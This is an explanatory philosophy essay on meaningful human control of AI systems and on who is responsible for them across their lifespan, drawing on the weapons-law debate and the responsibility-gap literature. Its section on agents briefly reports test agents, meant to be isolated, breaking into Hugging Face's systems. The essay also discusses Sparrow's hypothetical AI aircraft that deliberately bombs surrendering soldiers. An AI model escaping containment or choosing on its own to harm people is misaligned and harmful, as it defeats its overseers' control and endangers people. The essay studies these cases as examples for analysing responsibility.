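# Meaningful Human Control over AI Systems and Developers' Responsibility across a System's Lifespan

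## The demand for human control and the terms used to state it

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough control over an AI system to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Campaigners against autonomous weapons brought the phrase into use in 2013, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars, medical software and hiring tools. The idea links two questions that could be asked separately, whether anyone can control the system and whether anyone can be held responsible for it. Blaming someone who could not have made any difference is usually unfair, so a system that nobody controls might do serious harm for which nobody deserves blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

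Most writing on the subject focuses on the moment someone designs a system or the moment someone uses it. Many AI systems keep changing between those moments and for years afterwards.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

Human Rights Watch, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor readings rather than human input. In early 2013 a British minister assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But two years earlier the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal, provided that the aircraft's control system weighed the legal principles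 properly.

The two statements do not contradict each other, because somebody always sets the limits of a mission before the aircraft takes off. If that counts as human control, the promise rules out almost nothing. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law, responded to this ambiguity by asking the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It set out three minimum requirements. First, the people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and why the system has proposed a particular object as a target. Second, a person has to start the attack by a positive act. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome.

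Human Rights Watch had already classified weapons in 2012 by the human's role in an attack. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only when a person tells it to. With a human *on the loop*, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can call it off. With a human *out of the loop*, it attacks with nobody giving the order or watching to call it off. The terms also apply to civilian systems. A doctor who must confirm each finding before it enters a patient's record is in the loop, a safety driver in a self-driving car is on the loop, and a spam filter mostly runs with humans out of the loop.

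These labels don't specify whether the person knows anything or can do anything. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats, gives the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop by any definition but has no meaningful control. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe other ways control can fail in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. Or the person may have a working override but be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or misjudge what the machine can do.

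The same memo also describes a contrasting case, in which artillery shells carry sensors. A commander chooses a target area shortly before launch, and the shell searches that area for anything that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. Nobody confirms the target, but the commander may still have considerable control if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, because she can then find out what else is there. She gradually loses that control as the area or the wait grows, because tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines and move about.

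In a later background paper, Article 36 (2016) generalized this, stating that in equally complex environments, a technology that operates independently over a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable, and people have less control over it. The group added that the information behind a decision becomes outdated over time, and that accountability should extend beyond the commander to the people who produce and maintain the technology. Both points concern weapons, but they matter at least as much for software that stays in use for years.

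Critics complained that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 more or less agreed, but answered that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody said what kind of control was necessary. It had chosen "meaningful" to mark a threshold that still needed defining. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), described another ambiguity. People were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over a weapon, its critical functions or each use of it.

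The complaint that "meaningful human control" is vague has some force, because the word "meaningful" does not give engineers a specification to build to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the problem that policymakers and designers had a principle but no theory from which to derive rules or design guidelines. They proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking concerns how a system responds to human reasons, and tracing concerns whether its behaviour leads back to a person who understands it.

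### Where the UN talks stand

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was part of its appeal to diplomats. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) notes that many states welcomed the phrase after a cool response to a proposed pre-emptive ban. It left room for some autonomy in weapons, was understandable to people without technical training, and let governments put off the hopeless job of defining "autonomy".

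Agreement on what human control requires has come much more slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Their expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The experts agreed that such weapons need "control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly, before use as well as during it. Turkey then said for the record, according to another United Nations transcript, that it understands these words to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control.

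In November the treaty's review conference gave states two more years to "elaborate" an accord on autonomous weapons, without a commitment to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

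### Cars, clinics, hiring and agents

The phrase has spread outside the military faster than diplomacy has progressed. Abbink and colleagues apply it to automated vehicles, to software that recommends or decides (such as recruitment tools), and to robots in surgery and care. The fire-button problem occurs in each of these. The driver of a partly automated car may regain control too late to act. A recruiter who sees candidates ranked without reasons knows little more than the person watching the light. Even designers often cannot explain why a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, produced a given output. Several organisations, each with its own interests, are usually involved in making the product.

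Abbink and colleagues also rightly warn against overrating human control. A self-driving car, for example, does not get drunk. If a machine is faster, more accurate and free of certain human weaknesses, making a person approve its every move could lead to deaths. The demand is for control that is good enough to support responsibility, not for as much human intervention as possible.

The problem is more acute with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability and had meant to keep isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on these agents in August. People who write about agents use the term "oversight" more often than "meaningful human control", but they are asking for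 much the same thing.

### A system's lifespan and the people around it

Suppose a company builds software to find broken bones in X-rays, and a hospital buys it. The company first decides what the software should do and trains it, which means adjusting it on a large set of old X-rays until its answers match those of doctors. It then tests the software on X-rays not used in training. After the company releases the product, the hospital uses it and the company sends updates. Eventually someone retires the software, which takes some planning because the hospital still needs someone to read its X-rays.

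The system's lifespan is all of this, from design to retirement. The stages can repeat and overlap. An update may involve new training and should involve new testing, while the hospital is still using the old version.

The company is the *developer*, which builds the system and decides on its release and updates. EU law calls it the provider. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A doctor who reads X-rays with the software is its *operator*. The patient whose wrist is X-rayed is the *affected person*, who typically had no say in how the system was built, deployed or used.

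One party can hold several roles. A firm that runs its own driverless taxis is both developer and deployer. Roles can also shift over time. For example, a hospital that retrains the software on its own X-rays takes over part of the developer's work.

### Control, knowledge and four kinds of responsibility

Philosophers usually name two conditions for holding someone morally responsible, which are that the person had control over what happened and that they knew, or could have known, what they were doing. Both go back to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance make an action involuntary. A doctor can be excused for lack of control if the hospital's system automatically files the software's finding and she cannot change it. She can be excused for ignorance if last night's update made the software less accurate on wrists and nobody told her.

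Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. Aristotle observed that lawmakers punish people for ignorance they brought on themselves, for example by getting drunk. Similarly, a developer that never checks how its product performs in hospitals does not know about the failures, but that ignorance does not seem to excuse the developer. Responsibility therefore depends largely on what each party should have found out.

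In an organisation, different people can also meet the two conditions, knowledge and control. A nurse may have noticed that the software keeps missing fractures but have no power to switch it off, while a manager with that power does not know about the problem.

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about AI go wrong when people switch between them. Suppose the update causes the software to miss hairline fractures, and a patient goes home with a broken wrist that heals badly.

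*Culpability* means being open to blame for a past wrong. An engineer who saw the test results get worse and shipped the update anyway is culpable. If everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody is culpable.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those entitled to ask. The patient can expect the hospital to tell her what happened, and the hospital can expect the same from the company, whether or not anyone did anything wrong.

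*Active responsibility* is the forward-looking duty to ensure that harm is prevented and good aims are served. Someone should have been checking the software's accuracy after each update, with the authority to withdraw a bad one. That duty existed before the patient fell and would have existed even if no one had been harmed.

*Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and it may not require fault. A court might order the company to pay for the patient's treatment even if its engineers were careful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that tort liability and strict liability, which needs no fault, require only fairly simple causal control over events. Criminal responsibility typically requires more, including knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. They warn that assigning legal responsibility to people who do not meet the conditions for it may be unfair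 and hard to enforce in court.

Deciding who is responsible in one sense does not settle who is responsible in the others. If the company pays the patient, it is still an open question whether anyone deserves blame. If the engineer is dismissed, someone still has to take on the job of checking the next update.

### Responsibility for a system that keeps changing

According to Article 36's rule, control decreases the longer a machine operates on its own. The shell in its example searches a field for a short, limited time, but the X-ray software may run for ten years. In that time the company will replace parts of it, the hospital will buy new scanners, and doctors may start using it on children although the company tested it only on adults. The people who approved the original release made a decision about what was, in a sense, a different system. The people who work with it now did not build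 it and may not know what has changed. If responsibility requires control, it is unclear who is responsible for a system that keeps changing after release.

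## Whether learning systems leave nobody responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the paper that gave the problem its name, Andreas Matthias argued that machines which keep learning after they leave the factory will cause harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. Other philosophers have challenged the argument on several grounds, some successfully. The argument also assumes that makers lose sight of their machines after selling them, which was a reasonable assumption in 2004 but often isn't now.

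### The argument from lost control

Matthias begins with machines that don't learn. An operating manual lists what a device will do in normal use, and in his view the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by providing this list. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't explode in normal use. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of twenty minutes, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

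The argument about learning machines then goes like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She has to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between different courses of action.
2. The behaviour of a learning machine depends partly on what it picks up from its surroundings after it leaves the maker.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can sufficiently predict or control the behaviour that results.
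4. So the machine does some things for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias's clearest example is a set of lifts in an office tower, run by software that learns by trial and error where people are waiting. If there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software should learn to keep idle lifts there, and unlearn this when the conference ends. To do that it has to experiment, and some experiments go badly. Suppose an executive waits there for half an hour, misses a meeting and costs her company a lot of money. The manufacturer may have a mathematical proof that the system will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time, but nobody can use the proof to predict what a particular lift will do at a given time. Matthias also dismisses statistical assurances. He writes in a footnote that even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, this is no guarantee against errors.

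Matthias thinks programmers have gradually lost control. In an ordinary program, the programmer writes every line and can find the faulty one. A neural network has no such lines, so the programmer can only train it on examples and test its output. With reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in the lifts, the system keeps changing while people use it, so those tests go out of date. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. Some programs and robots also move around on their own, where their makers can't see them. He doesn't expect society to give any of this up, because simpler programs can't explore planets or control traffic.

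The argument proves less than he claimed, because he treats moral responsibility and legal liability together and concludes that the maker can't fairly bear either. Strict liability has never required this kind of control, so a legislature could make the lift company pay without contradicting any of the four steps.

One of his examples, software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available, also doesn't fit. The programmer deliberately made it err on the side of false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. If a healthy patient gets a cancer diagnosis, the cause is a trade-off the programmer made knowingly. It may have been the right trade-off, but the example hardly shows a programmer losing control of the system.

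### A war crime with nobody to try

Robert Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion by elimination in *Killer Robots*, a philosophy paper that shares its title with Article 36's report. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The bombing is deliberate, not a malfunction. The AI has recognised the surrender and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The same act by a human pilot would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial for it.

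The programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. Perhaps they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, and the buyers accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

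Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unreliable. But people want autonomous weapons because they can select targets, perhaps more accurately than a gun crew could. If the machine really makes the choice, the officer's orders influence it but don't determine it, and she would be punished for a decision she didn't make.

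The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To punish it, we would have to make it suffer, and its suffering would have to matter to us enough that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, whereas Matthias expected society to keep its learning machines and find new rules for them.

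Sparrow's argument depends on an unusual kind of machine. He says that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions that other long-range weapons don't. His machine must have aims of its own, enough that its acts no longer belong to the people who sent it, and yet not be enough of a moral agent to take the blame. He compares it to a child soldier. But people severely blame commanders who send children into battle. Sparrow could reply that these commanders are to blame for sending the children, but that nobody is to blame for the deaths of the particular civilians the children kill. That seems to excuse too much if the commander knew the children might kill civilians.

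Ruling people out one at a time also overlooks the possibility that several of them are partly responsible. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by looking at the whole chain of command, in which people of different ranks already share responsibility.

### Four gaps with different causes

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that people use the term "responsibility gap" for at least four problems.

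The *culpability gap* is the responsibility gap that Matthias described. An example is an avoidable crash involving a partly automated car. One company makes the car, another supplies its digital systems, a third supplies the machine learning, and the data come partly from other people's driving. Public agencies set the standards and license the drivers. Everyone has a good excuse, because nobody could have predicted the crash. The gap arises because many parties are involved and the software is unpredictable and opaque. The first cause predates AI, since large bureaucracies have long caused harm for which no individual seems blameworthy. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

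A *moral accountability gap* opens when people can no longer explain their conduct to each other. A doctor who relies on a neural network for a diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient the reasons for it, and the network's designers may not know them either. The main cause is that these systems are opaque, but companies make the gap worse by keeping their methods secret.

The *public accountability gap* concerns officials, who have a duty to explain themselves to citizens. Its cause is mostly organisational. When governments automate decisions, they move discretion from the case worker who meets the citizen to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not say why their software had misallocated welfare benefits in some US states.

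An *active responsibility gap* exists when people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. One example is the manager of a technology company who sincerely believes her product makes life more comfortable and that protecting people's privacy from it isn't her job. Another is a soldier who knows the laws of war but has too little training with a new weapon, or can't resist pressure from his superiors to misuse it. The causes lie in education, professional culture and motivation.

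Matthias's premises bear on culpability and, to some extent, on explanation, but they have little to do with the other problems. Even if the welfare software used no machine learning, citizens would still get no explanation, and a government could do a lot about that by requiring disclosure in the contract. The manager could find out more about the harm her product does if she thought that was her job. Her ignorance might later look like an excuse, but it results from neglecting her active responsibility.

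### Deciding to release an unpredictable machine

Even if nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, the people who decide to sell it or switch it on control those decisions, and they may know that the machine is unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a commander who knowingly sends such a system on a mission can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians, and so can a car company's manager or the head of a road safety agency who allows a car onto public roads knowing that its behaviour is too hard to predict. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in such decisions.

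Matthias anticipated this reply. In another footnote he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, and adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell. Blame for the sale isn't the same as blame for the half-hour wait, but people don't usually separate the two so strictly. A driver who speeds through a village can't predict whether a child will step into the road, but if he hits one, he is to blame for her injuries as well as for speeding. Knowing the risk is often all the knowledge that blame requires, so statistics are more relevant than Matthias thought.

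Marc Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) defends Matthias by appealing to the meaning of "autonomous". Champagne writes that the acts of a truly autonomous robot have no causal link to its origins, so if it spontaneously murdered people, it would make no difference whether Boston Dynamics, the Taliban or Disney had built it. This is hard to believe, because the builder chooses what the machine learns from and which behaviour to reward. Those choices make murder more or less likely, even if they don't determine any particular act. This might not be true of every possible robot, but it is true of the learning lift.

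A harder case is harm from a machine whose maker took all reasonable care in releasing it. The philosophers Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be culpable for such harm and don't think this is a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though the engineers did everything right, and society accepts this if the risk is as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it.

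Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some blameless harm is acceptable. They object that, although engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, people still dispute what it means for learning software. If technical experts set the standard, they also decide when they are blameless. Courts had a similar problem with medical negligence, and have tended to stop relying exclusively on doctors' opinions. The objection to Simpson and Müller is a good one, and it also makes it harder to accuse anyone of negligence in releasing a learning system. But it is an argument for writing a standard, which somebody can do, and it doesn't show that responsibility is impossible.

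### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Holding someone responsible can mean, for example, attributing an act to her character, demanding her reasons or imposing a sanction, and Tigard thinks the practice is flexible enough to deal with new machines. The strongest objection is that the practice may adapt by answering a different question. A family that wants to know who deserves blame for a fatal crash may learn only that it can demand a better design from the manufacturer, which would be useful but wouldn't tell the family who is to blame.

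Peter Königs grants that responsibility gaps may occur but doubts that they are bad. As Champagne reports his view, they arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, because a careless manufacturer remains blameworthy however autonomous its machine is. This considerably weakens the usual worry that companies will stop taking care if nobody can blame them.

Champagne answers that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, like a calamity, since one can't coherently say that a calamity has happened and that nothing about it is bad. But a definition can't settle whether it is bad that nobody is responsible in a particular case. Nobody is responsible for the vehicle lost in the Martian sandstorm, and this doesn't seem to bother anyone. If "gap" means only cases where responsibility is missing and we need it, Königs can still ask which cases those are.

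Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a better answer. Blame works as an incentive only if somebody can show who was careless, which is difficult when software is opaque and has many contributors. So a company could be blameworthy, as Königs says, and still have little to fear. Victims may also go without compensation, and people who want someone to be angry with may pick a scapegoat.

John Danaher goes further than Königs and welcomes some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) is about decisions in which every option does some wrong. Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it. Letting a machine choose could spare the doctor some guilt, and Danaher makes a decent case that this is a real benefit. But someone has to decide whether the machine should consider age, chance of survival or time spent waiting. The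 tragic choice then moves to the people who set the rule, and the family of the patient who died can reasonably ask them to defend it. The hospital may therefore still owe an explanation even if the doctor is spared the choice.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a gap in control. They argue that an accident may be nobody's fault if the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable, but that otherwise the people who built or approved the machine are to blame. On their view, we should worry less about finding culprits and more about machines that are riskier than they should be. Veluwenkamp has since proposed, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones: "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

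This is probably the most useful of the replies, since it gives engineers something to work on. A defender of Matthias can still point out that the level of risk can change as a system learns. A lift may be acceptable when people approve it and later learn to behave in a way that isn't. Somebody has to keep checking whether control is still good enough, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's choice between acceptable and unacceptable risk doesn't settle who that should be.

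### Too many people to ask

Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the difficulty is having too many responsible people rather than too few. He relies on a form of responsibility he calls *strict moral answerability*. A person is answerable for a harm in this sense if she caused or contributed to it and had a prior duty to guard against that kind of harm. This answerability is "strict" because she can have it without having done anything wrong. Answering means acknowledging her part, giving her reasons and sometimes apologising.

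The idea comes from a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Leading theorists of answerability say that the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. Kiener disagrees, arguing that if the driver shrugged it off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents, which would be a further harm. Kiener borrows an explanation from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians, and now that he has hit one, answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do.

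Kiener then applies this to a self-driving car. Carol, an engineer, has written software that speeds the car up when the road is clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan each contributed to the crash and had a duty to guard against crashes, so both have to answer for it. The same goes for any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed.

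In another version, though, Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same if his settings hadn't. Carol doesn't have to answer for this crash, because her system never took effect.

Kiener admits that having so many answerable people creates a dilemma, because nobody can question all of them and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people can volunteer to take responsibility, which would make it fair to question them first. That might work for a company that cares about its reputation, but it is less clear why anyone else would volunteer.

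One objection is that even if all these people answer, there might be nobody to blame. Kiener replies that if people had a fair and workable practice of answering to each other, it isn't clear why they would still need blame, except where the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. Many victims would probably disagree. Oimann and Tollon suggest in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of the debate about AI repeats an older one about how much resentment and similar attitudes matter to responsibility.

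Matthias wrote that calling a person responsible means either that she should be able to explain herself or that others may rightly resent, censure or praise her. Kiener has a strong case that people still have a duty to explain themselves after losing control of a system, but he hasn't shown that others may still rightly blame them.

A software company also differs from the lorry driver because its program is still running in thousands of other cars after a crash. "I did my best, and it was beyond my control" may be a good answer after the first crash, but it is a bad one after the fifth crash with the same cause if the company could have corrected the program in between.

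### When the maker can still see and change the machine

Premise 3 of Matthias's argument combines two claims, that the maker can't predict what a learning machine will do and that the maker can't control it. Learning supports the first claim but doesn't explain why the maker couldn't notice a problem and fix it. Matthias explains that partly by distance. He writes that an autonomous program or robot acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may not hear of a fault until much later and may be unable to step in. Sparrow's comparison with children who have left home depends on the same idea. Champagne makes it explicit, arguing that any pressure on developers has to come before release because afterwards they can truthfully say they have no causal link to what the robot does.

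The case changes if the manufacturer receives each building's waiting times every night and can switch off the learning or restore last month's settings from its office. It still can't predict that the executive will be stuck on Tuesday. If nothing similar has happened before and the manufacturer tested the system carefully, perhaps nobody is to blame for her wait. But if people on the 34th floor are still missing meetings in March, the manufacturer has known about the problem for weeks and could have stopped it. It then meets both of Matthias's conditions for responsibility, knowledge of the facts and a choice about what to do. Someone can control a system without predicting everything it does, as a sailor steers by correcting her course without predicting each gust of wind.

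If the maker can still observe and alter the machine, the conclusion holds only for harm that happens before the maker could reasonably have noticed and responded. Matthias himself now seems to think that makers have some control over what their machines do, since he told The Irish Times (2023) that anyone who wants to close the gap has to take on technology giants such as Google and Apple, and people rich enough to ignore the rules.

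The original argument is still strong in some cases. Some machines act too fast for anyone to step in, and a maker who reads the records afterwards can't undo what the machine did. The records may also fail to show that anything is wrong. A false cancer diagnosis looks the same as a correct one until somebody repeats the biopsy, so the maker needs information from the hospital as well as from its own software.

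Some makers can't observe or correct their machines after selling them. Matthias imagines a robot dog, an advanced version of a toy that Sony sold, which learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. If the dog learns in a family's flat with no connection to Sony, Sony can neither see the galloping nor stop it. But Sony would have chosen that design, perhaps for a good reason such as protecting the family's privacy, and it could have limited the dog's speed before selling it. A maker that gives up the ability to monitor and correct its product without any such reason or precaution is responsible for that decision, and can't use the resulting ignorance as a full excuse.

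## What makes human control meaningful

A developer that can monitor and correct an AI system has some control over it, even if it can't predict what the system will do next. But not every kind of control makes people responsible. If someone slips a powerful drug into a woman's tea, she still causes everything she does under its influence, but we don't blame her for it. The best-developed theory of meaningful human control takes its account of the right kind of control from a debate about responsibility for ordinary human actions.

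### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) asked what kind of control makes a person responsible for an action. As compatibilists, they think people can be responsible for what they do even if causes such as genes and upbringing fully explain it. They look at the process that led to the action, which they call the mechanism. A person has *guidance control* if the mechanism responds to reasons and is her own.

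A mechanism responds to reasons well enough if, in a fairly broad range of circumstances, a person using it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and would then act differently. Severe agoraphobia can prevent this. A woman with the condition may see someone in the street who needs help, agree that she ought to go out, and still be unable to leave the house. The test is about how the mechanism is disposed to work, so it doesn't matter whether the person could have brought about those other circumstances.

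The mechanism is her own if she has taken responsibility for it. She has to recognize, on the basis of evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may therefore react to her morally. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are someone else's. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin her way of deciding, so she can't blame it for the result.

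Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat autonomous systems as part of the mechanism through which people act. A machine can be part of how someone decides, just as a coin can. On this view, handing a decision to a machine doesn't automatically end anyone's responsibility. Responsibility depends on whether the whole mechanism, including the machine, still responds to human reasons, which they call tracking, and still belongs to somebody, which they call tracing.

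### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win. You go to make coffee, and when you come back he is serving for the match, so you switch off, sure that he has won. In fact, rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Later the match resumes and he wins. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

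Applied to a system, tracking is a pair of statements about a reason R and an action A:

- If R held, the system would do A.
- If R did not hold, the system would not do A.

The X-ray software would flag a wrist if it were broken and would not flag it if it were sound. The word "would" matters because a system can have given the right answer every time so far without tracking anything relevant. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but it was only checking for snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, whereas the X-ray software would not flag a sound wrist.

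Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to track both the facts and the reasons people have in light of them. A weapon, for example, should detect any children near its target and hold its fire because they are there. It could fail to detect them, or detect them and fire anyway. They don't demand perfect reliability, so probabilistic software can meet their standard, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose. A robot that looks after patients should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

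Engineers can also improve tracking without changing the machine. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists out. If the city later allows cyclists on that road, the car stops tracking a reason that matters, even though its software hasn't changed.

### Tracing

Tracing is familiar from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when she crashes, but we still blame her because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving.

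When machines are involved, responsibility for an outcome may trace back to someone else's earlier choice. A pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system ought to check beforehand that the system will allow the actions he may need to take. If he skips the check and then cannot avoid a collision, he can be responsible for it. But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty to make such checks possible without undue difficulty.

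Their condition requires that at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

Tracking can hold where tracing fails. Suppose the X-ray software reliably flags broken bones in adults, doesn't flag sound ones, and sends unclear images to a doctor. Its engineers know that it works badly on small children, but they don't feel responsible for how hospitals use it. The doctors accept responsibility for every diagnosis, but they believe the software works at any age. If the hospital happens to see only adults, the software does what everyone has reason to want, but nobody both knows its limits and feels responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same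 split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it, and conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

Tracing can also hold when tracking fails. Suppose the software has learned that images from the portable scanner, which staff use for badly injured patients, usually show fractures, so it now flags images because of the scanner rather than the bone. The developer's chief engineer discovers this, understands what it will do to patients, and knows that they could rightly blame her for leaving it alone. She has both kinds of understanding that tracing requires, but tracking fails because the software would flag a sound wrist if the image came from the portable scanner. There is somebody to blame, but the software won't be under meaningful human control until she fixes or withdraws it.

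A system can meet both conditions and still do something terrible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack that gains her a military advantage. Because the weapon responds to her reasons and she understands it perfectly, they say it is under meaningful human control and she is culpable. So although meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good, it isn't sufficient.

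### Near and distant reasons

The tracking condition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may belong to an operator, a designer or a legislator. A self-driving car should follow the traffic laws and some of the unwritten customs of the road, but not necessarily its driver's personal interpretation of them. If it doesn't speed when the driver is late for work, it may still be under meaningful human control, even though it isn't following the driver's reasons.

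Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how far they are from the action. A near reason concerns what to do now, such as whether to brake for a pedestrian. Plans, values and social norms are more distant. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, explains that distant reasons concern why a system adopts a strategy, and near reasons how it carries the strategy out. A system can respond to one kind and not the other. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of a car that brakes, merges and yields flawlessly but fails to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

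The scale helps designers find reasons they might overlook, but a reason's distance from the action doesn't determine its priority. Near reasons mostly matter because of distant ones. Braking for a pedestrian, for example, matters because the pedestrian's life does. The difficult conflicts are between the distant reasons of different people. An employer wants to fill vacancies cheaply, applicants want a fair chance to show what they can do, and a hiring tool may be unable to serve both fully.

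Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because they disagree about the norms it should follow. The condition therefore doesn't give engineers a neutral test, since a definition that settled the disagreement would itself be an undefended moral choice.

### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

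The commander's unlawful attack raises a different problem. Philosophers distinguish *motivating* reasons, the considerations that people act on, from *normative* reasons, the considerations that really count for or against an action. The weapon responds to the commander's motivating reason, military advantage, but not to her normative reasons, which include the lives of the civilians she is about to kill.

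In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons. He thinks most people in the debate are wrong to take tracking to concern something like motivating reasons, and that designing systems to track the wrong kind is morally problematic. For example, if a hospital manager cares only about shortening the queue, software that rushes patients through without a proper examination would track his motivating reasons very well.

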